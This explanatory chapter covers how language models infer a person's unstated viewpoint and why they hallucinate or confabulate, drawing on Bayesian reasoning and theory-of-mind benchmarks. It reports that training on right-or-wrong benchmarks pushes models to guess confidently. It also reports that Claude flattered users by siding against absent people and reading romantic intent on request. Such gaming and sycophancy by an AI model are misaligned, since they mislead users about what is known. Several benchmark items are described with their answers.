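# Inference and hallucination when language models work out a person's unstated viewpoint

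## What it means to infer a viewpoint that nobody stated

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue or answer whatever a user types. People use chatbots built on such models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to work out what somebody else thinks, wants or feels. Often they can supply only an email, a few text messages or a page of a story in which the person never says. The *unstated viewpoint* is whatever the person believes, wants, feels or intends but has left out of that text. The *evidence* is only the text about the person that the model has to work from. *Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict or explain behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who introduced the term in a paper about chimpanzees, thought "theory" the right word partly because nobody can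 observe mental states directly, so they have to be inferred.

### One message, five answers

Take this message from a colleague:

> I've read your draft. Happy to go with whatever the team decides. I won't be at Thursday's meeting.

The person who wrote the draft pastes it into a chatbot and asks what she thinks of the draft. She hasn't said. Here are five answers a model might give, made up for illustration:

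1. "She has read it and will accept the team's decision."
2. "She probably has no serious objection to it."
3. "Women often soften criticism at work, so she likely dislikes it more than she lets on."
4. "She resents that nobody consulted her, and she is boycotting the meeting."
5. "She doesn't mind if the project dies, or she would come on Thursday."

The first is a restatement. It is safe but barely helps answer the question, because someone can accept a decision about a draft while holding almost any opinion of the draft.

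"She probably has no serious objection" goes a step beyond what she said. She has read the draft, is leaving the decision to others, and knows she won't be in the room to argue. Most people with a serious complaint would mention it at that point. The "probably" is needed because she might also be busy, tactful or past caring. A *supported inference* is a conclusion like this one, which goes beyond the words but is made likely by the evidence and stated with matching confidence. "She loves it" would not be supported, even though it is also based on the word "happy".

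The answer about women is based only on the pronoun in the user's question. Concluding that she thinks the draft is too expensive because she works in finance would be the same kind of inference. This is *stereotype substitution*, which means filling a gap about an individual with what is typical of a group. One way to spot it is to imagine that she had written a different message. The line about women softening criticism would fit just as well if she had written three paragraphs of praise, so it isn't based on what she actually wrote.

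The boycott story depends on three claims that are not in the message: that nobody consulted her, that she minded, and that her absence on Thursday has a motive. Each is an *invented premise*, meaning a fact, motive or event that the conclusion depends on but the evidence doesn't contain. The reasoning from those premises is good, since a colleague who felt snubbed might well stay away. A dentist's appointment would explain her absence equally well, but the boycott story ties all three of her sentences together, and a reader can easily mistake that neatness for insight.

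These four answers match the labels grounded, reasonable, stereotype and fabricated, which *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) uses to check what chatbots claim about their own users.

Suppose the user mentioned earlier in the chat that the manager plans to use Thursday's meeting to decide whether to cancel the project, and that nobody else knows. The last answer then wrongly assumes that the colleague knows this too. This is *viewpoint drift*, a slide from what the person knows or assumes to what the model, the reader or a typical person would know or assume. The answer's one factual assumption is true, and its logic is fine, since someone who cared would turn up. The error can be harder to catch than the boycott story, because a user who checks the facts will find them all correct.

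*Over-inference* means claiming more about a person than the evidence supports. The stereotype, the boycott, the drifting answer and "she loves it" are all examples. *Under-inference*, the opposite failure, means declining to draw a conclusion that the evidence makes likely. The careful-sounding reply "There is no way to know what she thinks" would have been under-inference, because the message gives the user some reason to expect no fight from her.

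### Hallucination and confabulation

"Hallucination" is the usual word for a model making things up, but researchers do not agree on what it covers. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats it as the opposite of faithfulness (consistency with a source text), which it distinguishes from factuality (being true of the world). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use it for confident, plausible falsehoods. In their example, three chatbots gave three different wrong answers when asked what "PGGB" stands for, and none answered "I don't know".

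In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They want to reserve the word for confident errors, so that a model which openly expresses doubt does not count as hallucinating. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate confident errors from expressed doubt, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. Under this definition, "there is no way to know what she thinks" is not a hallucination, though it is still a poor answer.

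Neither of the common definitions fits unstated viewpoints very well. Only someone who knows the colleague's real opinion can call an answer false, and often she is the only one who does. Defining hallucination as unfaithfulness to the text covers the boycott story, but a strict reading of that definition covers too much. Kim and colleagues recount that early surveys counted unverifiable additions to a source as one type of hallucination. "She probably has no serious objection" is such an addition, because nobody can verify it from the message. By that rule, every inference about an unstated viewpoint, however good, would be a hallucination.

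In the chapters that follow, *hallucination* means any fluent model statement that is false or lacks support. Taken literally, this definition includes even a sensible inference that turned out to be wrong, so those chapters mostly use narrower terms.

The most important of these is *confabulation*, a hallucination about a person's mind or circumstances that the model presents as if it had read it in the text. The boycott story is the clearest case. The word comes from psychiatry, where a patient who confabulates gets details of a story wrong without realising it. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued for the term in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* because hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and language models don't perceive anything. The comparison with patients is loose, since it doesn't imply that a model has memories or beliefs about itself.

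"Confabulation" has other meanings in the technical literature, and they conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with something irrelevant, such as the random number that varies a model's output from run to run. Its example is a question about which protein the drug sotorasib targets, which a model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that no rephrasing, instruction or resampling corrects. If the model's first answer about sotorasib was wrong, they would call it a "semantic illusion", because another try gets it right. A model may repeat some invented stories about colleagues every time and others only once, so a finding about "confabulations" from either paper can't simply be applied to such stories.

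### A true claim and a supported one

Asking the colleague what she thinks and marking the answers right or wrong would be useful, but it would answer a different question.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, the traditional analysis of knowledge lists truth, belief and justification as separate conditions. Someone who guesses correctly meets the truth condition but not the justification condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes the philosopher Marshall Swain on this point: "Lucky guesses do not constitute factual knowledge".

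The model had no basis for the boycott story, even if the colleague really is boycotting the meeting because nobody consulted her. She could have sent the same message if she were going to the dentist, and the model would have had just as much reason to tell the boycott story. She might also think the draft is dreadful but have accepted a job elsewhere and not be bothered to argue. In that case, "She probably has no serious objection" would mislead the user, but it would still have been the best reading of her three sentences.

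Work on summaries makes the same distinction. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of how well models summarise passages, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful to the passage. Sun and colleagues apply the distinction when scoring claims about people. A language model acting as judge labels each claim using only the three facts the user has revealed, then separately checks the claim's accuracy against a fuller profile that the assistant never saw. A guess that happens to match the profile still counts as over-inference, because an assistant in real use would have no such profile to consult.

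The user may not care about justification. They want to know what the colleague thinks, and a true answer tells them that however the model reached it. Support matters mainly because it makes a true answer more likely, and the next section works through the probability for a text of three sentences. But the user reading the boycott story can't tell whether it is true. If the model produces such stories whenever a message is short, most of its users will get stories that are wrong.

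Grading answers about the colleague by truth alone would also reward lucky guesses. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty, so a guess can only help. A model graded this way on the colleague's views would gain a point whenever a motive it invented happened to be true, and lose nothing when it was false.

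### Where people ask, and how researchers judge the answers

A large share of these questions are about conflicts and relationships. In *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life*, a *Time* article, Haupt (2026) describes people pasting in a text message and asking what the sender meant, or recounting an argument blow by blow. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of a sample of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and that 12% of those conversations were about relationships. Anthropic found Claude agreeing that an absent person was in the wrong when it had only the user's account, and helping users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. People ask the same sort of question about work. One prompt given to chatbots in *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues,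 2026) is about a supervisor who has been cold in two meetings although nothing explicit happened.

In other settings, the model supplies a viewpoint that nobody asked about. A model summarizing an email thread might turn "happy to go with whatever the team decides" into "supports the draft", and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell that this is an inference. Personal assistants that remember their users can store such a conclusion and use it in later conversations. Readers of fiction also ask why a character left or what she suspected, and the author may have settled the answer or deliberately left it open.

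Researchers have used four different standards for calling an inference sound, and the same answer can meet one standard and fail another. For example, if the colleague really is boycotting the meeting, the boycott explanation matches her own account even though the text doesn't support it.

One standard is *an answer fixed by the story*. Researchers write or choose a story that makes clear who saw and heard what. A prompt reproduced in *PICTURE* (2026), a paper on theory of mind in language models, has the model assume that characters hear everything while they take part in a conversation and nothing while they are absent. By that rule, the answer about the dying project is wrong, because the colleague was absent when the user learned of the plan. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading Too Much Into It?* that such tests can miss the ordinary case in which one piece of behaviour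 fits several explanations and no answer key exists.

Sun and colleagues base their labels on *support in the text*. A judge compares each claim with the evidence and decides whether the evidence justifies it. A claim can meet this standard and still be false of the actual person.

Researchers can also compare the model's answer with *the person's own account*. This method can count a lucky guess as a success, and the account may be wrong, because people are tactful or forget. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes an extreme case, in which patients with severe memory impairment fill the gaps with false memories that they sincerely believe.

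The remaining standard is *the model's reasoning*, either the steps it writes out or its internal activity. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gave models messages whose senders only implied what they wanted. For example, mentioning a present for a mother suggests that the sender wants appreciation, while mentioning a portfolio piece suggests that they want criticism. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could usually tell which of the two the sender wanted, though the wording alone partly revealed the answer. This kind of evidence may not show whether the model's reply uses what the probe finds.

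## Theory: how much a short text can support

Working out what the colleague thinks of the draft means reasoning backwards, because the user has only her words and her opinion is one of their causes. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes the forward direction in three steps. A person has beliefs about how things are and desires about how they should be, forms an intention to communicate something based on them, and then produces words to carry out that intention. None of these steps is certain, so people who share an opinion of a draft may write different emails, and the same email could come from someone who liked the draft or someone who disliked it.

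### Bayes' rule and the colleague's message

Bayes' rule is the formula for running such steps in reverse:

> P(dislikes | message) = P(message | dislikes) × P(dislikes) ÷ P(message)

The left side is the *posterior*, the probability that she dislikes the draft given that she wrote this message. P(dislikes) is the *prior*, the probability we assign to her disliking the draft before we read the message. P(message | dislikes) is the *likelihood*, the chance that someone who dislikes the draft would write these words. P(message) is the chance that someone would write these words, whatever they think of the draft.

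Nobody has measured these quantities for the colleague, so the figures are only illustrative. If the prior probability that she dislikes the draft is 0.3, and the chance of this wording is 0.4 if she dislikes it and 0.1 if she doesn't, the posterior is (0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.63. If the 0.1 is raised to 0.3, the posterior falls to 0.12 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.36. The conclusion from the same message changes from "she probably dislikes it" to "she probably doesn't" only because the guess about how contented people write emails changed.

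The ratio between the two likelihoods determines how far the message should shift the prior. If both kinds of people were equally likely to write this message, the posterior would equal the prior, and the user would have learned nothing from it about which kind of person wrote it. The answer about women softening criticism is a prior presented as if it had been inferred from the message.

A posterior of 0.63 for dislike may seem to clash with the answer "She probably has no serious objection", which counted earlier as a supported inference. But people dislike plenty of drafts without seriously objecting to them. Suppose a third of the people who dislike it (0.1 of everyone) have a serious objection, and that such a person would send so mild a message only 5% of the time. Leaving the overall 0.4 for dislikers unchanged, the results are:

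| Chance of this wording if she doesn't dislike the draft | Probability that she dislikes it | Probability that she has a serious objection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Changing one debatable number reverses the claim about dislike but barely affects the claim about a serious objection. Even if people with serious objections were as likely to write this way as others who dislike the thing, the top right figure would rise only to 0.21. So a cautious model could reasonably tell the user not to expect a serious objection, but it should be much less sure about whether she likes the thing.

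Whether 0.1 or 0.3 is the better estimate depends on what the user had asked the colleague. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are being cooperative, which includes saying as much as the occasion requires. When a speaker says conspicuously less, listeners look for a reason. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy job that mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance, and the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an *implicature*. If the user had asked the colleague for her opinion of the draft, she would normally have said so if she liked it, and 0.1 seems fair. If the user had only asked whether she'd be there on Thursday, her silence about the draft's quality is unsurprising, and 0.3 is closer.

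An implicature is something the speaker intends the listener to work out. The colleague might be hinting at dislike, or trying to hide it and failing. Bayes' rule applies the same way in both cases, but the user may want to reply very differently to each.

### Why a fuller story is less likely

Each detail that a model adds to its account of the colleague multiplies the probability by another number below one. The probability of dislike alone is 0.63. If one in five people who dislike the draft and write like this also resent that nobody consulted them, the probability of dislike and resentment together is 0.63 × 0.2, or about 0.13. If three in ten of those resentful people would also stay away from Thursday's meeting in protest, the probability of all three is about 0.04. Even with 0.8 for each added detail, the full account is only 40% likely.

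This is easy to miss because the story is so neat. A resentful colleague who is boycotting the meeting would quite likely write these three sentences, so the likelihood of the message given the story is high. But readers want the probability of the story given the message, which also depends on how common such resentment is before the message is taken into account.

Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, build a version of this gap into a formal account of how people infer one another's beliefs. Their observer generates candidate accounts of another person's mind and gives each a fit score *f* between 0 and 1 for how well it explains what the person did. Confidence accumulates across candidates, for instance by the formula

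> C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…

and once it passes a threshold the observer adopts the best-fitting candidate. Suppose a dentist's appointment explains the colleague's message with a fit of 0.7 and the boycott explains it with 0.75. Confidence after both is 1 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.925, which clears the threshold of 0.90 in their simulation, and the observer settles on the boycott. Gurney and Marsella point out that this number measures confidence that the behaviour makes sense. It doesn't show that the chosen explanation is the only good one, and in this case half of the confidence-building came from a rival.

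### Several viewpoints, one text

Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, which means that the evidence is compatible with several conclusions. This is usual for short texts about people. Three sentences can rule out a few viewpoints (she hasn't refused to read the draft) and make others less likely, but many remain possible.

Asking what the person has been exposed to can shorten the list. Most earlier Bayesian models of mind-reading take a person's beliefs as an input, whereas Gurney and Marsella derive them from the order in which she encountered each piece of information and how much she trusts its source. In their example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". If Sam has read the label and can't see inside, she has a false belief about the contents. If she has never come across the bag, she has no belief about it. Similarly, the colleague has never heard of the manager's plan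 to cancel the project, so she can't be indifferent to that threat. The theory predicts that observers who overestimate someone's exposure will credit her with beliefs she has no basis for, and that observers who underestimate it will miss beliefs she does have. So far, Gurney and Marsella have supported this prediction with a computer simulation showing that their definitions are consistent, but not with data from human participants.

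Even when the user or the model knows what the colleague has seen, they need background knowledge to work out what she thinks of it. A model restricted to her words could only restate them. In the calculation above, the prior and both likelihoods came from outside her message.

Background knowledge of this kind consists of general claims about people, such as "Most people with a serious complaint would mention it", and a user who knows the office can judge whether they hold there. An invented premise is a claim about one particular person, such as that nobody consulted her. General claims can also do harm when a model hides them or treats them as certain. "If she normally praises work she likes, this may mean she has reservations" states the assumption behind the inference so that the user can check it, while "She has reservations" leaves it out.

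### How human readers fill gaps

Human readers also supply what a text leaves out, and in the 1990s psychologists argued about how much of this they do automatically. According to the *minimalist hypothesis* of McKoon and Ratcliff (1992), readers automatically make only the inferences that rest on easily available information or that they need to connect neighbouring statements. They make other inferences deliberately, building on the automatic ones. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*, instead proposed a *constructionist* theory, in which readers search for a meaning that serves their own goals, is coherent across the whole text, and explains why people act as they do. According to a passage reproduced in Vanderbilt University's *Comments on Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso* (2019), this theory predicts that readers will infer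 the causes of events and characters' larger goals, but not consequences or the smaller steps towards a goal, because those don't explain anything.

The colleague's three sentences connect well enough without a motive for her absence, so a minimalist reader could understand them without inferring one, but a constructionist reader would want to know why she isn't coming.

The line between the two theories was never very sharp. *Minimalism versus constructionism*, a reply to McKoon and Ratcliff, argued that connecting neighbouring statements often takes the sort of processing that constructionists describe. Experiments from around the same time had suggested that the reader matters as well as the type of inference. *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, by Noordman, Vonk and colleagues, reviews a series of them. In one, people read "Chlorine compounds make good propellants, because they react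 with almost no other substance." The sentence makes sense only if a propellant mustn't react with the product in the can. For some readers, the text had already stated this premise. The others should have been slower if they were inferring it as they read, but they weren't reliably slower (3.9 seconds against 3.8). In a follow-up, the text stated the opposite of the premise, and 76% of readers who were looking for ways to improve the text didn't notice.

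When the experimenters first asked "How do spray cans work?", the reading times differed more, at 5.4 seconds against 4.7. Readers who had a reason to care now made the inference. Economics experts made similar inferences from economic texts, but non-experts did not. When the subject was familiar, ordinary readers made such inferences without prompting. In one story, a girl looking for a room to rent finds a large one where nobody may make music. Readers inferred that she wanted to make music, and afterwards they confirmed this about as fast as readers whose text had stated it.

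So what readers infer depends a good deal on their knowledge and goals. Gerrig and O'Brien (2005), in *The scope of memory-based processing*, attribute automatic inferences to ordinary memory, in which incoming words activate related knowledge. This partly supports both sides of the dispute, since "easily available information" can include a great deal for a reader who knows the subject.

The rented-room result bears most directly on the colleague, because it concerns an unstated wish. Readers inferred the wish from a single clause, and it was then as accessible to them as something they had read. A user who asks "what does she think of my draft?" also gives the model a goal much like the question about spray cans, on a subject as familiar as renting a room. If models resemble readers here, they would fill in the most under these conditions. But reading times show only that people drew an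 inference, not whether it was a good one.

### Training and scoring that reward guessing

None of this explains why a model would tell the boycott story confidently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to both stages of a model's training.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a correct statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is correct. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the judging task, if its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data reasonably well. A model can't reliably judge facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, unless they appear often enough in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training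 data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

Later training should teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but developers tune their models to do well on tests, most of which reward guessing by grading answers only as right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues found this grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*.

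Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.63 to the colleague's dislike, and a correct answer earns 1 point. With a confidence target of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so "she dislikes it" has an expected score of 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the expected score is −2.7 and the model should not answer. Ordinary grading has no penalty for wrong answers, so even a story with a 4% chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer.

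This argument carries over directly to tests built on stories with a known answer, since many of them use the same right-or-wrong grading. It applies less well to the colleague. Somebody has to know the answer to apply a penalty, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out cases that depend on context outside the prompt and the reply, such as a user who asks about phones and means landlines. A private opinion is always context of that sort. The model can't have memorised the colleague's view of this particular draft, because no training data contains it, but what she writes gives some evidence of her view, as it wouldn't of her birthday. "I don't know" is the right reply about a stranger's birthday, but here it would be under-inference. Kalai and colleagues note that hedging, leaving out details and asking questions can also signal uncertainty, but their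 theory covers only the choice between answering and abstaining, which is usually the less interesting one for an unstated viewpoint.

### Strong associations that override the text

A model can also go wrong when the prompt contains all the information it needs. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) study cases where the prompt supports one answer but a common association in the training data favours another. In their example, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because short distances are commonly associated with it, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

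In the simplest form of their theory, the prompt suggests two candidate answers but favors neither, so the one with the more frequent association wins. In the terms used for the colleague, the two likelihoods are equal, so the prior determines the answer.

Their test, TrapQA, has two parts. For the first, they took pairs of similar scientists from Wikipedia and wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit both, each with one added fact that ruled out one of the pair. When given only the two names to choose from, the models' error rates ranged from 2.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, with little reasoning) to 37.2% (DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning). Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately to check whether the models knew them, and often they did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low reasoning setting, answered both separate questions correctly in 61% of the cases it got wrong. When the prompt included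 both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

The second part has 500 everyday choices in which the deciding fact is in the prompt. In one, the model has to choose how to tell a lighting operator about a spare cable while the operator is running cues during a live performance. The right answer is to send a message over the headset, but one of the models chose to tap the operator on the shoulder and talk. Gemini got 3.6% of these choices wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Gemini had helped to write the questions about scientists, so its low error rate on those questions may overstate its ability.

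These results show that models sometimes fail to use facts they have. They are weaker evidence that frequency in the training data is the reason. Hu and colleagues couldn't inspect that data, and their one rough check on frequency counted against a simple version of the theory, because models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. Their conclusion that the errors come from specific associations, such as one between a person and an award, is plausible, but nobody has measured those associations.

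The everyday choices are the closer parallel to the colleague's email, because the model is given all the relevant text. Suppose she had written that she would be at the dentist on Thursday. A model that still explained her absence as a protest would be making the car-wash mistake, and TrapQA gives some reason to expect this occasionally. But her actual message gives no reason for her absence, so the model has no stated reason to ignore. A model that relies on "people who skip meetings are often unhappy" is using a prior, as any reader must, and goes wrong only if it treats that prior as stronger than it is. TrapQA can't detect this kind of error, since every question in it has a correct answer. Hu and colleagues also don't test open-ended invention.

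### Simulating a person from a few words

Of the three accounts, only Andreas's is about viewpoints from the start. Text on the internet comes from millions of people who disagree, but each document mostly comes from one person with fairly consistent beliefs. A model that predicts the next word well therefore has to work out what sort of person is writing.

Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed both. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels. After five propositions, the network's internal state revealed the type of author with 98% accuracy.

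That figure is about as high as it could be. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes both has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing all five propositions from the same set, and would then look exactly like an author who believes only that set. The best possible accuracy is 98% after five propositions, 92% after three and 67% after one, so even a perfect reader would often be wrong about a very short text. The toy world also has only three kinds of author, whereas the people who might send the colleague's message differ in many more ways.

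Real language models can do something similar for a person described in a text. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a passage about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the passage made Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the passage said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then explained why Pat was mistaken. It kept Pat's belief separate from the facts. In the physicist version, the passage gave the model almost no information about Pat except a profession, so the successful prediction relied on the same kind of inference as assuming that a colleague in finance worries about cost.

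The account also suggests how confabulation might arise. A model produces a reply piece by piece, partly at random, without starting from a settled picture of the person, and each piece constrains the rest. Once the words "she resents" have appeared, the most likely continuation is one that fits a resentful colleague, and the reply becomes more coherent and detailed without any new evidence. Some genres, especially fiction, also encourage invention.

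Andreas based the argument on models from 2022 and earlier, and warned that the experiments showed only narrow aspects of belief and intention. Chatbots since then have had much more training after pretraining, and they write as an assistant advising the user, so any simulation of the colleague is indirect. Researchers have separately tested whether models can reverse their own predictions about people coherently, as Bayes' rule requires. A user can test the piecemeal account by asking the same question again. If the boycott began with a chance choice of words, the model should sometimes answer with the dentist instead.

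## Story experiments: does the model keep to what the character knows?

Asking a model the same question twice shows whether its answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Wrong answers are easier to catch with stories. The writer decides who was in the room and who opened the letter, so a question about what a character knows has a fixed answer.

A story's author decides what a character can't know, but predicting what the character will do next usually also requires guessing what they want. That guess is a problem for some of these tests.

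### From the false-belief task to ordinary stories

In the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner published in 1983, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and a second character moves it. The experimenter then asks where the first character will look for the object. Anyone who names the new place has assumed that the first character knows about the move, which the audience saw but that character did not.

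People answered the false-belief questions correctly 83% of the time on a set of 12 such stories, according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026). *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarizes earlier research on language models, which found that they respond to whether the character saw the move but do worse than people, and that small changes to the story lead them to wrong answers.

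Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* that the task also helps the model a good deal. A question like "What does Sally think is in the box?" prompts the model to keep track of knowledge, and a story about a moved object gives it two locations to choose between. A user who pastes in the colleague's message gives no such help. If the user has also mentioned the manager's secret plan to cancel the project, the question "will she come on Thursday?" doesn't indicate that she hasn't heard about it.

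### What will the character do next?

Yang and colleagues took their title from research suggesting that chimpanzees can't track what other chimpanzees know, but they tested only people and language models, on two tasks.

In the next-action task, the reader learns one fact that a character couldn't know, and has to predict what the character will do. In one example, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog. Out of Mark's sight, the dog stops beside an injured person. Mark will look for the dog rather than call 911, because he doesn't know anyone is hurt.

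Yang and colleagues took 500 stories from two short-story websites and shortened them automatically. GPT-5 searched each story for a fact that would matter to a character who couldn't have known it, and added one if it found none. It then wrote a question with two actions, one for a character who lacks the fact and one for a character who has it. Human annotators checked everything and revised about 40% of it. They also deleted giveaways such as "not knowing", so that the model being tested would have to work out from common sense what the character had missed. The final set has 500 questions, on stories averaging 93 words.

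For the detection task, GPT-5 rewrote one event in each full story so that a character said or did something that depended on knowledge they couldn't have. The models then read the 500 flawed stories and 500 sound ones, and had to decide whether each contained a logical error and, if so, where. Each story was about 600 words long.

| | Next action | Sound stories passed | Flawed stories caught | Detection overall |
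|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 82% | 70% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 88% | 48% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 28% | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 93% | 27% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 10% | 51% |

Yang and colleagues call most of the models' scores near random. But on the next-action task, the wrong option is always what the character would do if they knew the hidden fact, so a model that scores 50% may be using that fact about half the time rather than guessing.

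The human scores come from two people answering 50 questions per task. With so few questions, a score of 76% could easily be ten points too high or too low, so the human lead over Claude in detection may not be real. The human lead on next actions is too big to be explained by the small number of questions.

All six models whose answers the paper prints got one item wrong. In the story, the narrator wanders into an alien control room full of symbols the narrator can't read. The reader is told that the symbols on a big green button mean "Double-press Recall". The narrator presses the button once, alarms go off and officers burst in. The question is whether the narrator will ask the officers for an escort or double-press the button. The human answer was the escort, because the narrator can't read the label and has no manual. Every model chose the button, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the narrator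 now knew it took two presses. Gemini noticed that the text included a translation of the symbols, but not that the translation was only for the reader.

That item isn't entirely fair, because the "I" who can't read the symbols is also the person telling us what they mean. In another item, a man gives a bride a small box after her wedding, unaware that she has planned a thank-you dance with him, and the official answer is that he slips out. He can't be waiting for a dance he hasn't heard about, but many guests would stay for the toasts anyway. If many items were like this, some of the models' errors would be disagreements about how people behave. But the human participants agreed with the official answers 92% of the time, so there can't be very many such items.

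In the detection task, models missed real flaws and also flagged stories that had none. In one flawed story, a girl named Beatrice does chores for an old woman in the forest and privately thinks of them as "secret witch training". Later, a duke who has been searching for her uses the same phrase, though nobody has told him about it. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all judged the story consistent. Gemini's explanation claimed that the narration calls the old woman's account "the truth", which it doesn't.

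Gemini's more common mistake was to find faults in sound stories, which it did nearly three-quarters of the time. In one, Jason drifts away from his girlfriend Ellie at college and marries somebody else, and the narrator remarks that he didn't see or speak to Ellie again. Thirty years later his wife leaves him, Ellie phones, and they have dinner. Both Gemini and GPT-5 marked this as a contradiction, but most readers would take the remark to cover only the years of the marriage. Gemini's 86% on flawed stories is higher than the human score, but a model that finds fault with most stories will also catch most of the real errors. So many false alarms would be a serious drawback in a model used to check another model's answers for drift.

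Longer reasoning didn't clearly help with either task. Telling the models to consider what each character knows raised next-action accuracy by 14.8 points on average. A later chapter covers such prompts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since replaced all the models in the table.

### Naming a mental state and using it

GPT-5 got 42% of these next-action questions wrong, even though it had drafted them. When told to look for a gap in a character's knowledge, it could find one and work out what followed, but it often didn't do this when it was simply reading a story.

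In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) measured this difference directly with 1,147 two-sentence stories set in shops, schools, hospitals and offices. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions, which in this case ask whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three crowdworkers all judged valid in every respect.

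GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the awareness questions correctly, 64.4% of the behaviour questions and 40.0% of the questions about reasonableness. GPT-4o scored 95.6%, 49.5% and 15.3% on the same three types of question. OpenAI's o1-preview did best on behaviour, at 84.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best on reasonableness, at 65.8%.

Since each question has two possible answers, a score of 15.3% can't come from guessing. GPT-4o must have been answering a different question fairly consistently, most likely whether it is sensible to buy mouldy crisps. It isn't for the reader, who knows about the mould, so this looks like viewpoint drift from Mary to the reader. The wording may also have contributed, because "was that reasonable?" leaves open whether to judge by what Mary knew or by the facts. But Gu and colleagues found that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than models did.

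Another story shows how drift can produce an invented premise. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control rather than offer to help. When prompted to think step by step, it gave the same answer and justified it by describing a neighbour "knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, though nothing in the story gives the neighbour reason to suspect this.

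The one newer score comes from Yang and colleagues, who report 77% for GPT-5.4 on SimpleToM but don't split the figure by question. If it is an average of all three questions, the comparable figure for GPT-5 is 67.7%. Most of the improvement must then have come on behaviour and reasonableness, because GPT-5 was already close to the maximum on awareness.

A model that fails the behaviour question may lack the ability to answer it, or it may not be using information it already has. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model of the mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%, so a good part of the problem was that the model didn't use an answer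 it could already give.

Worked examples raised the model's behaviour score about as much, to 66.0%, but lowered its reasonableness score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the examples had taught it to keep the character's knowledge in mind, both scores should have risen.

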